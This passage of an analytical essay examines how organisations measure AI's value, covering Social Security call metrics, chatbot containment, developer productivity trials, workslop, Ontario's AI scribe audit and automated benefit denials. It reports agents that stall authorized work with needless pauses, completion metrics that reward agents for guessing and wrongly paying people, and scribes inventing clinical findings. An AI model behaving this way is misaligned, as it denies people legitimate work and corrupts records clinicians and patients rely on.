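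Through April 2025 the agency also counted each automated response as a separate call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about office locations was counted twice. SSA OIG treats the automation counts as accurate only from May onward. The number of callers served fell from 6.6 million in April to 5.1 million in May, but a surge in calls after a new benefits law was also fading, so the drop doesn't measure the overcount.

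In the survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the survey, so it excluded the half of served callers who dealt only with automation. The agency reviews transcripts of automated calls and collects comments through its website, but the audit gives no resolution rate from either source.

The share of calls the line resolved depends heavily on the missing resolution rate for automated calls. If 87% holds for every caller who reached an employee, staff resolved about 29 million calls. The line then resolved 64% of all the calls it received if automation resolved 90% of the calls it handled, or 49% if automation resolved half. These are shares of calls, not of people, so someone who gave up on Monday and got through on Tuesday counts once as a failure and once as a success. The agency could narrow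 the range by asking the same survey question at the end of automated calls, though people who hang up early would still not answer it.

### Callbacks that count as no wait

The agency's strategic plan aimed to reduce the "average speed of answer", the time callers spend on hold before they reach an employee. When the estimated wait is more than five minutes, the agency offers to call people back so they can hang up. If they accept the first offer, the agency records their wait as zero.

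This rule lets the average fall without anyone getting help sooner. If 100 callers each hold for an hour, the average is 60 minutes. If 75 of them accept a callback that also takes an hour to arrive, the average drops to 15 minutes, although every caller still speaks to an employee after an hour.

Something similar happened on the real line. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives an average of 59 minutes for callers who stayed on hold until someone answered. The audit gives 108.6 minutes for those who waited for a callback. Counting the callbacks first as zero and then at their actual length, the average for the 33.1 million callers who reached an employee is

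(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) / 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes

The first result is close to the published average, which is 15 minutes in the audit's appendix and 15.9 in Nextgov's article. The plain mean of the twelve monthly figures is 16.0, so the two sources may weight the months differently. Using Nextgov's figure for callbacks, 111 minutes, would raise the second result to 96.

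The agency has a reasonable defense. A person waiting for a callback can cook dinner or work, so 95 minutes overstates the time spent on the phone. Its spokesperson told Axios that staff had prepared the figures with a "long-held measurement methodology", so they did not invent the zero to impress Warren. The auditors also recalculated the monthly metrics from the underlying data and found them accurate.

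But the agency gives callers no estimate of when a callback will come, which is awkward for someone who can't answer a phone at work. If three attempts to reach the caller fail, the agency counts the call as abandoned. It also cancels any callbacks still outstanding at the end of the day, so a caller who has waited all afternoon may have to start again. Neither average includes the time callers spend waiting for these callbacks.

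After the audit, the Social Security Administration (2025) said it had cut the "average wait time" from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. The figures are correct for the average speed of answer, but the label is misleading. In September, callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average and callers who took a callback waited 62, so no mix of the two groups could average 7 minutes.

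The improvement itself was real, because the measures that the agency left out of its headline moved the same way:

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Wait for callers who held | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min |
| Wait for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

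From October to September, all four fell by between 43% and 63%. The average speed of answer was therefore a decent guide to whether service was improving, and Bisignano was right about the direction. But it was a bad guide to how long people waited, so Warren was right to distrust the level.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from automation. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5. Those employees do none of their usual work on the days they answer phones. Managers told the auditors that they were monitoring waiting times at the local offices and had found no major problems, but the auditors did not verify this. If service at the offices suffered, the phone metrics would show only the faster answers, as in Holmström and Milgrom's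 model of a worker with one measured task and one unmeasured one.

In the spring of 2025 the agency published how long callbacks took, but it removed the figure that summer, along with the other live and year-to-date wait figures. It kept the average speed of answer, the number of callers served, the calls that automation handled and the share of calls answered within various times. According to Nextgov, Bisignano explained that he did not want to discourage people from calling. Long published waits could well have that effect, but retirees could also see from them that they should set aside the morning, which they could not learn from an average of 7 minutes.

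### Calls saved and jobs cut

A count of contained calls can do more damage when a company uses it to decide how many staff it needs. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia credited its voice bot with reducing calls by 2,000 a week, while the union said calls were rising. The bank later reversed its 45 job cuts.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If staff took 50,000 calls a week before the bot arrived and demand then grew by 3,000, a bot that kept 2,000 calls from reaching them would leave them with 51,000. The bank could claim 2,000 calls saved, even though its staff had 1,000 more to answer than before, because the saving is measured against the 53,000 they would have taken without the bot. To decide about jobs, the bank needed to know how many calls still reached staff and how long each one took.

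Even the figure for calls saved could be too high. If 600 of the 2,000 contained callers rang again and got through to a person, the bot would have saved 1,400 calls and delayed 600. The calls left for staff may also be longer on average, because a bot tends to handle the quick ones.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had better evidence than a containment rate when it began to rely on its AI assistant. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Yet in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered.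 Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human agent.

Klarna kept using the assistant but changed what it offered alongside it. In November 2025 the company credited the assistant with doing the work of 853 agents, more than at the launch, and with saving about $60 million.

The launch figures don't show the problem that Siemiatkowski later described. One possible reason is that the assistant and the staff handled different kinds of cases. If the assistant takes the simple questions and passes on the hard ones, equal satisfaction scores don't show that it is as good as a person, because the staff's scores come from harder cases. Klarna would have had to assign similar cases to each at random to compare them fairly. The figure of 700 agents also leaves out how the conversations ended, since it only converts them into labor.

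### Returns are easier than billing disputes

Customers who use chatbots get difficult cases resolved far less often than easy ones, according to a 2023 customer survey by the consultancy Gartner. They got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17% of the time. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that New York City cites these figures in its case for regulating automated customer service.

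With those rates, a bot that received 80% returns and 20% billing disputes would resolve about 50% of its cases, or about 25% if the proportions were reversed. A company could therefore double its bot's resolution rate by changing which customers it sends to it. It could also report a respectable overall average while the bot failed to resolve most billing disputes.

The survey deserves some weight because Gartner asked customers whether they had got what they needed, which measures outcomes better than a count of closed chats does. But Gartner sells research and advice to companies that run service departments, so it has a commercial interest in findings that make the subject look difficult. The figures also come from 2023 and are weak evidence of what current models can do. They don't include the rate at which human agents settle billing disputes, which may also be low because some customers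 dispute charges they owe. The gap between the two kinds of case is more likely to have lasted than the rates themselves, because a bot often needs permission to refund money, which a better model doesn't provide.

### What New York would make companies count

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules against "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps sending a customer back to the same useless options. According to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, the rules would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. That includes old phone menus as well as chatbots built on language models.

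The main requirements, as Brinsa and Sundaram describe them, are these:

- A business must tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine.
- It may not promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or wrong information.
- If it offers no route to a person, the city presumes that it is breaking the rule, and the business has to prove otherwise. An acceptable route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait.
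- If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can offer an alternative, such as a contact form or a callback with a stated timeframe.
- Fines start at $525 for a first violation and rise to $3,500 for the third and later ones. Violators would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed.

The commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters that companies have used technology to ignore complaints and stall refunds, and that he expects AI to make this worse. The rules were still a proposal in mid-November, when WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their customer service chatbots and to comment before the city finalizes the rules. The city held its hearing on November 19 and scheduled the comment period to end in December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint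 Portal* (2026).

For measurement, the most important part is a duty to compile certain figures at least once a year. These include the number of automated interactions that the system resolved without a transfer to a human, and the number that involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa points out that the second figure is a check on the first. A company would have to count the customers who came back as well as the conversations its bot kept away from staff. Together, the figures would distinguish bots that have identical dashboards but leave very different numbers of problems unsolved.

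The first figure depends on what a business may count as "resolved". If it can count a customer's silence, as Intercom does, the figure will effectively be a containment rate. A stricter test, such as whether the refund arrived, would measure the outcome but take more work to apply.

The second figure misses customers who give up for good, as Brinsa notes. The 72-hour limit also suits some problems better than others. A customer who can't log in will probably try again the same day, but one who is promised a refund within five working days has no reason to complain until after the 72 hours have passed. A bot that made false promises about refunds could therefore have a low repeat rate. Counting repeats over 30 days as well would catch many of these cases, but it would also include more customers who return about something unrelated.

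The rules would also require logs of what happened when a customer asked for a person. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* explains that the logs would show whether the customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, but not whether anyone then corrected the charge or returned the promised call. Social Security, for example, cancels leftover callbacks at the end of the day. Brinsa similarly objects that a transfer is worth little if the employee who picks up has no power to reverse a charge.

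California has chosen a simpler target, the time it takes a customer to reach a person. AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires companies with revenue of at least $500 million to connect customers to a live agent within 15 minutes, according to Lee's *Customer Service Wait Times* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, and PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) says companies that can't meet the deadline can offer a callback instead. Time to reach a person is easier to audit than resolution, and the limit gives customers a way out of a loop. But companies reporting their performance under the law will face the same choice as Social Security about whether to count the time a customer spends waiting for a callback.

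## Output counts in software and office work

Software teams count merged changes, which are edits added to a shared program, and some also count lines of code. Office managers count documents. Both count the hours that AI is said to save. All of these measure output, and each can rise without any gain in value.

For example, a developer can solve the same problem in 300 lines instead of 100 or split one change into four, and an analyst can write a second report that nobody reads.

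Hours saved, like output counts, can overstate the value of AI. The figure is usually an employee's guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that doesn't matter much to the project. If the dashboard would take 40 hours by hand and takes 2 with AI, the researcher can truthfully report saving 38 hours. But without AI the researcher would have skipped the dashboard, so building it used up 2 hours of the week.

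### Minutes saved and minutes added

Saving a writer time can also take up other people's time. Suppose an employee uses AI to draft a memo in 20 minutes instead of 60. The memo is longer and vaguer than one written without AI, so each reader needs 10 extra minutes to work out what it means.

| Minutes | 2 readers | 4 readers | 12 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by the writer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
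| Added for readers | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Net saving | 20 | 0 | −80 |

A survey of writers would show 40 minutes saved in every column. Such a survey can also understate the benefit of AI. If the tool made the memo clearer and saved each reader 2 minutes, it would save 64 minutes in all on the memo with 12 readers.

In software, the readers are the colleagues who review a change before it goes into the program. The software company Atlassian describes AI-written summaries of changes that save the author five minutes but take each reviewer an extra fifteen. With two reviewers, the team loses a net 25 minutes, while its dashboard shows one more merged change. Review is then the unmeasured task in Holmström and Milgrom's model, except that the person who neglects it may not be the one who has to do it.

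Some problems appear much later. Atlassian's post cites a GitClear analysis of 623 million lines of code changes between 2023 and 2026, in which duplicated code rose by 81% and refactoring, the tidying of existing code, fell by 70%. A developer who fixes a fault in one copy of duplicated code may leave it in the others. AI use grew over the same years, but that alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change.

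### How fast developers feel they are working

Even the people who use AI may misjudge how much time it saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR with 16 developers. The developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

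Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown has since ended. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
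|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

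A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* of holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. AI had probably stopped slowing such developers down by late 2025, and coding tools have improved a great deal since, but these trials can't establish the size of the gain.

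The gap between felt and measured speed may have outlasted the slowdown, but there is little direct evidence for it. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, the trial with 16 developers, that had compared the two for the same people on the same measure.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 gives indirect support. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

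If people still overestimate the time AI saves by as much as they did in 2025, about 40 percentage points, managers can badly misjudge how much it helps even when it does help. Someone who feels three times as fast believes that a task takes 67% less time. Subtracting 40 points leaves a true saving of 27%, or about 1.4 times the speed. A company that cut a team from 30 to 10 based on the threefold figure could do only about 14 people's work. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and it could have shrunk as people got used to the tools.

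Estimates of hours saved also depend on what people compare their work with. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers in Atlassian's annual survey who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. METR's respondents, by contrast, thought that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The tools did not get worse in that year. Atlassian's respondents may have begun to compare their work with the previous year's, when they already had AI, instead of with work done by hand. A manager who tracked hours saved might conclude that the tools were failing while they were improving.

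Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why developers in the first trial failed to notice that they were slower. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points to two clues in the study: many developers found work with AI easier, and screen recordings showed more idle time when they used it. People may mistake less effort for less time, much as the Turkish students who copied answers did not notice that they had learned less. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using the tools, so an employer that judged the tools by return rate would have called them a success. Easier work is also a benefit, but a count of hours saved is not meant to measure it.

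### Delivery speed and stability

Faster coding helps users only if the changes reach them and work. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, therefore measures both the throughput and the instability of software delivery. Throughput covers how often and how quickly changes get into live software, and how quickly a team recovers from a failed release. Instability covers the share of releases that need an urgent fix and the share that are unplanned repairs after an incident.

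In 2024 DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, people who had adopted AI more fully instead reported higher throughput, but still more instability. They also reported better code and greater personal effectiveness.

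That survey's positive findings about AI deserve more suspicion than its negative ones. DORA scores people's adoption of AI by how much they use it, rely on it and trust its output. People who trust AI may also think well of the work they do with it, which would produce a link between adoption and effectiveness even if AI had no effect. That bias can't easily explain why the same people report more failed releases.

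A small rise in the failure rate matters more when the number of changes is also growing. A team that makes 100 releases a month and has to fix 5% of them urgently has 5 failures a month. If it doubles its releases, it has 10 failures at the same rate, or 12 if the rate rises to 6%. Spotify's monthly merged changes have more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company reviewed its controls and changed how it tests software, monitors it and reverses bad changes.

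The rise from 5% to 6% comes from DORA's sample calculation of the return on AI coding tools, which InfoQ (2026) describes. The calculation puts the cost of the extra downtime at $344,000, but both rates are assumed. DORA (2026) expects most organizations to go through a temporary dip in productivity and stability before the benefits arrive, partly because staff must spend time verifying what AI produces. This is plausible, but it also gives managers an excuse for a failing project, because they can't tell during a dip whether it is temporary. Setting a recovery deadline before the rollout would help.

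Companies that sell software for engineering teams have measured activity directly, with mixed results. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found, in two years of data from 22,000 developers, that merge rates rose by 16.2% while incidents per merged change more than tripled. Faros disputes DORA's view that good engineering practices protect a team from such problems. In August 2026 data from CircleCI, the success rate for builds of teams' main code was recovering from a five-year low. But *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that most teams were still not delivering faster, because they were starting more work than they could review and combine. The results are compatible, since a change can pass its automated checks and still fail in use. However, both companies sell remedies for the problems they describe.

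People can also easily blame AI-written code for an outage that has another cause. GitHub, which hosts code for much of the software industry, had five incidents in August 2026. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) attributes them to rapid growth in the use of GitHub's automation service, Actions, and its AI assistant, Copilot. AI use added to the load on GitHub's systems, which is different from AI writing a faulty change. To find out whether AI-assisted changes fail more often, a company would have to label them and compare them with handwritten changes of similar size and risk.

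### An office assistant that staff liked

Output is harder to check in office work than in software, because a document has no equivalent of a failed release. From October to December 2024, Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other programs. It published the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (August 2025).

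According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied. Staff saved a little time on most kinds of task, and the most on writing. Scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. The evaluation, quoted in Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity".

About 70% of the licenses went to volunteers, who probably liked the idea of Copilot to begin with, and only about 300 participants agreed to have their data analyzed, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. That weakens the satisfaction score. The failure to find a productivity gain is also weak evidence that there was none, because the department had designed the evaluation around time savings, satisfaction and compliance with its rules on acceptable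 use. It left value for money to a later study. The department learned that staff liked Copilot and saved some time, but it could not tell how they used that time.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a larger trial, with 3,549 staff, and adds a comparison survey to its survey of 1,716 users. The comparison helps to separate Copilot's effect from other changes at work. But if the answers are staff's own estimates of time and quality, it can't correct for a mistaken belief that Copilot makes people faster. To do that, the department would need a measure such as the time from a claim's arrival to a correct decision.

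### Workslop

Researchers use the term "workslop" for AI-generated content that looks like finished work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. It saves the writer time but wastes the time of those who read it. The preprint *Workslop* surveyed 962 full-time American desk workers, of whom 52.7% admitted to sending workslop and 38% said they had received it from colleagues.

The Decoder reports an estimate, from an earlier survey of 1,150 desk workers, that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. These figures match if the monthly cost applies only to the 41% of respondents who had received workslop. Applied to all 10,000 workers, it would come to about $22 million a year. The estimate also relies on recipients' memories of how much time they lost, so it has the same weakness as writers' reports of time saved. To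 find the net effect, a company would need to subtract these costs from the value of the time that AI saved on good documents.

In the same survey, 42% of recipients said they trusted a colleague less after receiving workslop from them. If they then check that colleague's later work more carefully, even the good documents take longer to read.

Dashboards can't easily pick up the extra time spent reviewing AI-generated work, partly because people hide their use of AI. In a University of Melbourne survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own, according to the university's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*. A manager who sees staff spending longer on review may have no way to connect the extra time with the tool that shortened the drafting.

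Managers can also cause the problem. Sending workslop was more common among people whose organizations encouraged them to use AI and who had little say over when to use it. That is only a correlation, but it fits Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’*, which reports that the researchers blame organizational pressure more than laziness. A target for AI use would probably lead to more workslop, since employees can meet it by sending colleagues text they don't need.

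### Large rewrites that engineers could check

Some of the gains from AI in 2026 were too large to dismiss as wishful thinking. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how he moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer did most of that work with a team's support and put the AI bill at about $120,000.

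The same engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That is a guess about work without AI, the kind that METR's developers got wrong. But even if a team could have done the job in six months, GitHub finished sooner and with much less labor.

These projects are convincing because the old program provides an unusually good standard for judging the new one, not because of their line counts. Engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results thousands of times with little effort. For Bun, they can run the same JavaScript on each version. When the results differ, they know where to look, and an AI agent can use the difference to correct its own work.

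Tests can miss faults in situations nobody thought to test, and a rewrite that faithfully copies the old program also keeps its bad ideas. A rewrite is worthwhile only if the new version is faster, safer or easier to maintain, which engineers have to measure separately. Most office documents can't even be checked against an earlier version, because no older memo already contains the right advice.

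### What a profit figure can add

Profit should show whether AI helps a business overall, because it reflects the time of writers, readers and reviewers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. While 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier.

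Review and rework could explain part of that difference, but the survey can't show that they do. The 37% is a share of respondents, not of companies with audited results, and many respondents may be unable to separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that happened that year. A company can also gain a lot from AI and keep none of it as profit, for instance if its competitors gain as much and they all cut their prices. And even if the share stayed flat, the companies that already benefited could be benefiting more.

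Among those who answered questions about their own use of AI, 72% were executives or senior managers. 31% of these senior respondents reported a strain such as mental fatigue or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 47% of middle managers and other staff.

Tinkoff and colleagues also single out the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organization's earnings and describe its value as significant. These respondents were twice as likely as others to say their organizations had defined ways to measure AI's contribution. Measurement may have helped those organizations drop tools that didn't work. But an organization that doesn't measure AI's contribution has little basis for reporting one, so some of the other 94% may be doing just as well without knowing it.

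## Outcome measures that teams leave out

Reviews of published papers and surveys of the teams that build AI show what people measure when they evaluate it. In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 academic and industry papers on AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a database.

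| Kind of measure | Share of papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 83% | Task success, accuracy, speed |
| Safety and governance | 53% | Failure rates, compliance |
| Human-centered | 30% | Trust, satisfaction, return rates |
| Economic | 30% | Cost savings, time saved |
| Any measure over time | 5% | Whether performance drifts |

These categories don't separate outcome measures from other measures. A paper counted as human-centered if it reported a satisfaction score, and as economic if it estimated time saved. Some technical measures do record outcomes, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests.

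The percentages are also approximate. The review gives technical shares of 96% for academic papers and 87% for industry ones, which can't average to 83%. It cites a McKinsey report on the economic potential of AI for its claim that companies often realize less than 25% of forecast returns, but that report is a weak source for results already achieved. Papers also may not show everything companies measure, since a firm may track refunds or hospital readmissions without publishing them.

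For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in use or in pilots and interviewed 20 teams. Most respondents (80%) gave raising productivity as a reason for building their agent, while only 12% gave reducing risk. The interviewed teams commonly measured productivity by how long a task took from start to finish. Pan and colleagues suggest that ease of measurement helps explain what teams build, because teams can measure time immediately but need much longer to confirm a reduction in risk.

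Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with the software or staff that would otherwise do the work. Most cared whether its output was right, and 74% of those who answered that question had people check it. But unless the team logs the corrections these experts make, it has no record of how often the agent is wrong. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found similar uncertainty at 27 companies with AI products. At 63% of them, staff had little confidence that a new model improved the product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it.

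Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that companies already evaluate their systems in use, through A/B tests and operational data. But they argue that clicks, speed, return rates and task completion show whether a system meets the deployer's goals, not whether it serves the user, for instance by helping the user check an answer. These measures may not even show whether the deployer's goals are met. For example, a bank that wants to settle card disputes correctly can't learn from a completion rate whether it has done so.

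*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that completion rates also reward agents for going ahead when they should stop and ask. Suppose a payroll agent receives 100 requests such as "give Sarah a bonus", and in 20 of them the name fits two employees. An agent that guesses has a completion rate of 100%, even though it pays the wrong person about 10 times. An agent that asks completes only 80%, because it is waiting for answers on the other 20.

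Agents can also disrupt authorized work by stopping to ask needless questions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran preliminary tests of software that makes agents stop. It blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, but only 75–92% of authorized tasks remained usable. A team would therefore need to record both how many of an agent's pauses were necessary and how many necessary pauses it skipped.

Teams often leave out five other measures, for different reasons:

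| What goes unmeasured | Case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the output is correct | Medical notes in Ontario | Cost, and nobody clearly responsible |
| Whether people who don't complain were treated correctly | Fraud findings in Michigan and denials in Medicare | Incentive |
| Whether staff keep their skills | Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway | Delay |
| Whether a small group does as well as the average | A benefits office, with invented figures | Cost of large samples |
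| Whether the system harms people who don't use it | A hospital meeting in Ontario | Ownership and attribution |

### Medical notes that nobody checks against the visit

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. This saves typing. The doctor can easily tell whether the draft reads well, but it is harder to judge whether it is correct, because the doctor has to remember what the patient said.

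The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the province chose 20 suppliers of AI scribes. Supply Ontario, its purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the notes the scribes produced. The notes from all 20 approved suppliers contained errors.

| Error in the test notes | Suppliers, out of 20 |
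|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content, such as a referral or a blood test | 9 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed them in both notes | 6 |

One invented statement was "no masses found", when nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. The suppliers produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. If any supplier ran a recording several times and sent in the best result, the test overstated its product's performance.

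Supply Ontario measured accuracy before it approved the scribes, but gave the result little weight. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. A bidder needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any single criterion, so it could score zero on accuracy, bias controls and system security and still earn up to 407.

Any weighted total without minimum scores for each part can hide a failure in one of them, including the total that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose as a remedy for narrow evaluation. Their example weights technical performance at 0.3, human factors at 0.25, stability over time at 0.2 and fit with the setting at 0.25. A system with zero on human factors and perfect marks on the other three would still score 0.75 out of 1.

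Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, saying that the scored criteria and the mandatory requirements in an earlier stage together gave them enough. But in that earlier stage, suppliers only had to attest that they complied. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), written by doctors who use scribes, treats this reliance on suppliers' own statements as a more important finding than the invented content. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future.

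Will Falk, a health consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the audit judged scribes from 2024 and did not look at current use. He adds that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also reports that the findings cover tools available through summer 2025. Falk is right that the test can't establish how often today's scribes make mistakes. It couldn't establish this for the older scribes either, because two recordings can show that errors occur but not how common they are in ordinary visits.

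Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to check the software's draft notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The number of errors that reach patients' records depends on how many the doctors catch. Suppose 5,000 doctors each sign 20 notes a day and 5% of the drafts contain a serious error. Then 500 faulty notes enter the records each day if doctors catch 90% of the errors, and 2,000 if they catch 60%.

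More than 5,000 physicians have joined the program, and there are no reported cases of patient harm so far, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because patients seldom read the note and a doctor who missed an error when signing it has no reason to report one. If another doctor later relies on a wrong drug name in the note, the mistake may look like ordinary human error.

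The auditors want the software to make doctors confirm that they have reviewed their notes. This would create a record, but a busy doctor can tick a box without reading. Comparing each draft with the signed note would cost little and show what doctors corrected, but not what they overlooked. Finding what they overlooked requires comparing signed notes with recordings of the visits, at least for a random sample. The patients would have to consent, and a clinician would need perhaps ten minutes per note, or 50 hours for 300 notes. A province could afford this, but it isn't obvious who would pay, because Supply Ontario approves the suppliers, health-care providers buy the software, and each doctor answers only for their own notes.

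### People who do not complain

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that searched claims for signs of fraud. It used fixed rules, not the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. When records didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Penalties were as high as four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected them from wages and tax refunds.

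Michigan later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings made automatically by MiDAS, its unemployment insurance system, and concluded that roughly 93% were wrong. Until then, the agency could point to many fraud cases and rising income from penalties. MiDAS treated a lack of response as evidence of guilt, much as Intercom's support bot treats it as evidence of a solved problem. Counting objections therefore reveals little about whether the people who didn't object were wrongly accused or still needed help.

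Health insurance produces a similar gap. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets approval first. Some private plans that provide Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, already use AI in this process, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

Patients and doctors challenge few denials. The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* describes an analysis by Archelle Georgiou, a former healthcare executive, who found that people appealed only 7% of denied claims and won two-thirds of those appeals. Her data was limited and covered insurers in general, so it can't show whether denials involving an algorithm are wrong more often than others.

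Applied to 1,000 denials, her figures leave most of the question open:

| Out of 1,000 denials | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 47 |
| Appealed and upheld | 23 |
| Never appealed | 930 |

An insurer could truthfully report that fewer than 5% of its denials were overturned, while a critic could say that two-thirds of those reviewed on appeal were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4.7%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.7%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. Two-thirds is probably too high for all denials, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Some reversals also happen because the doctor supplies a missing document, not because the insurer misjudged what it had.

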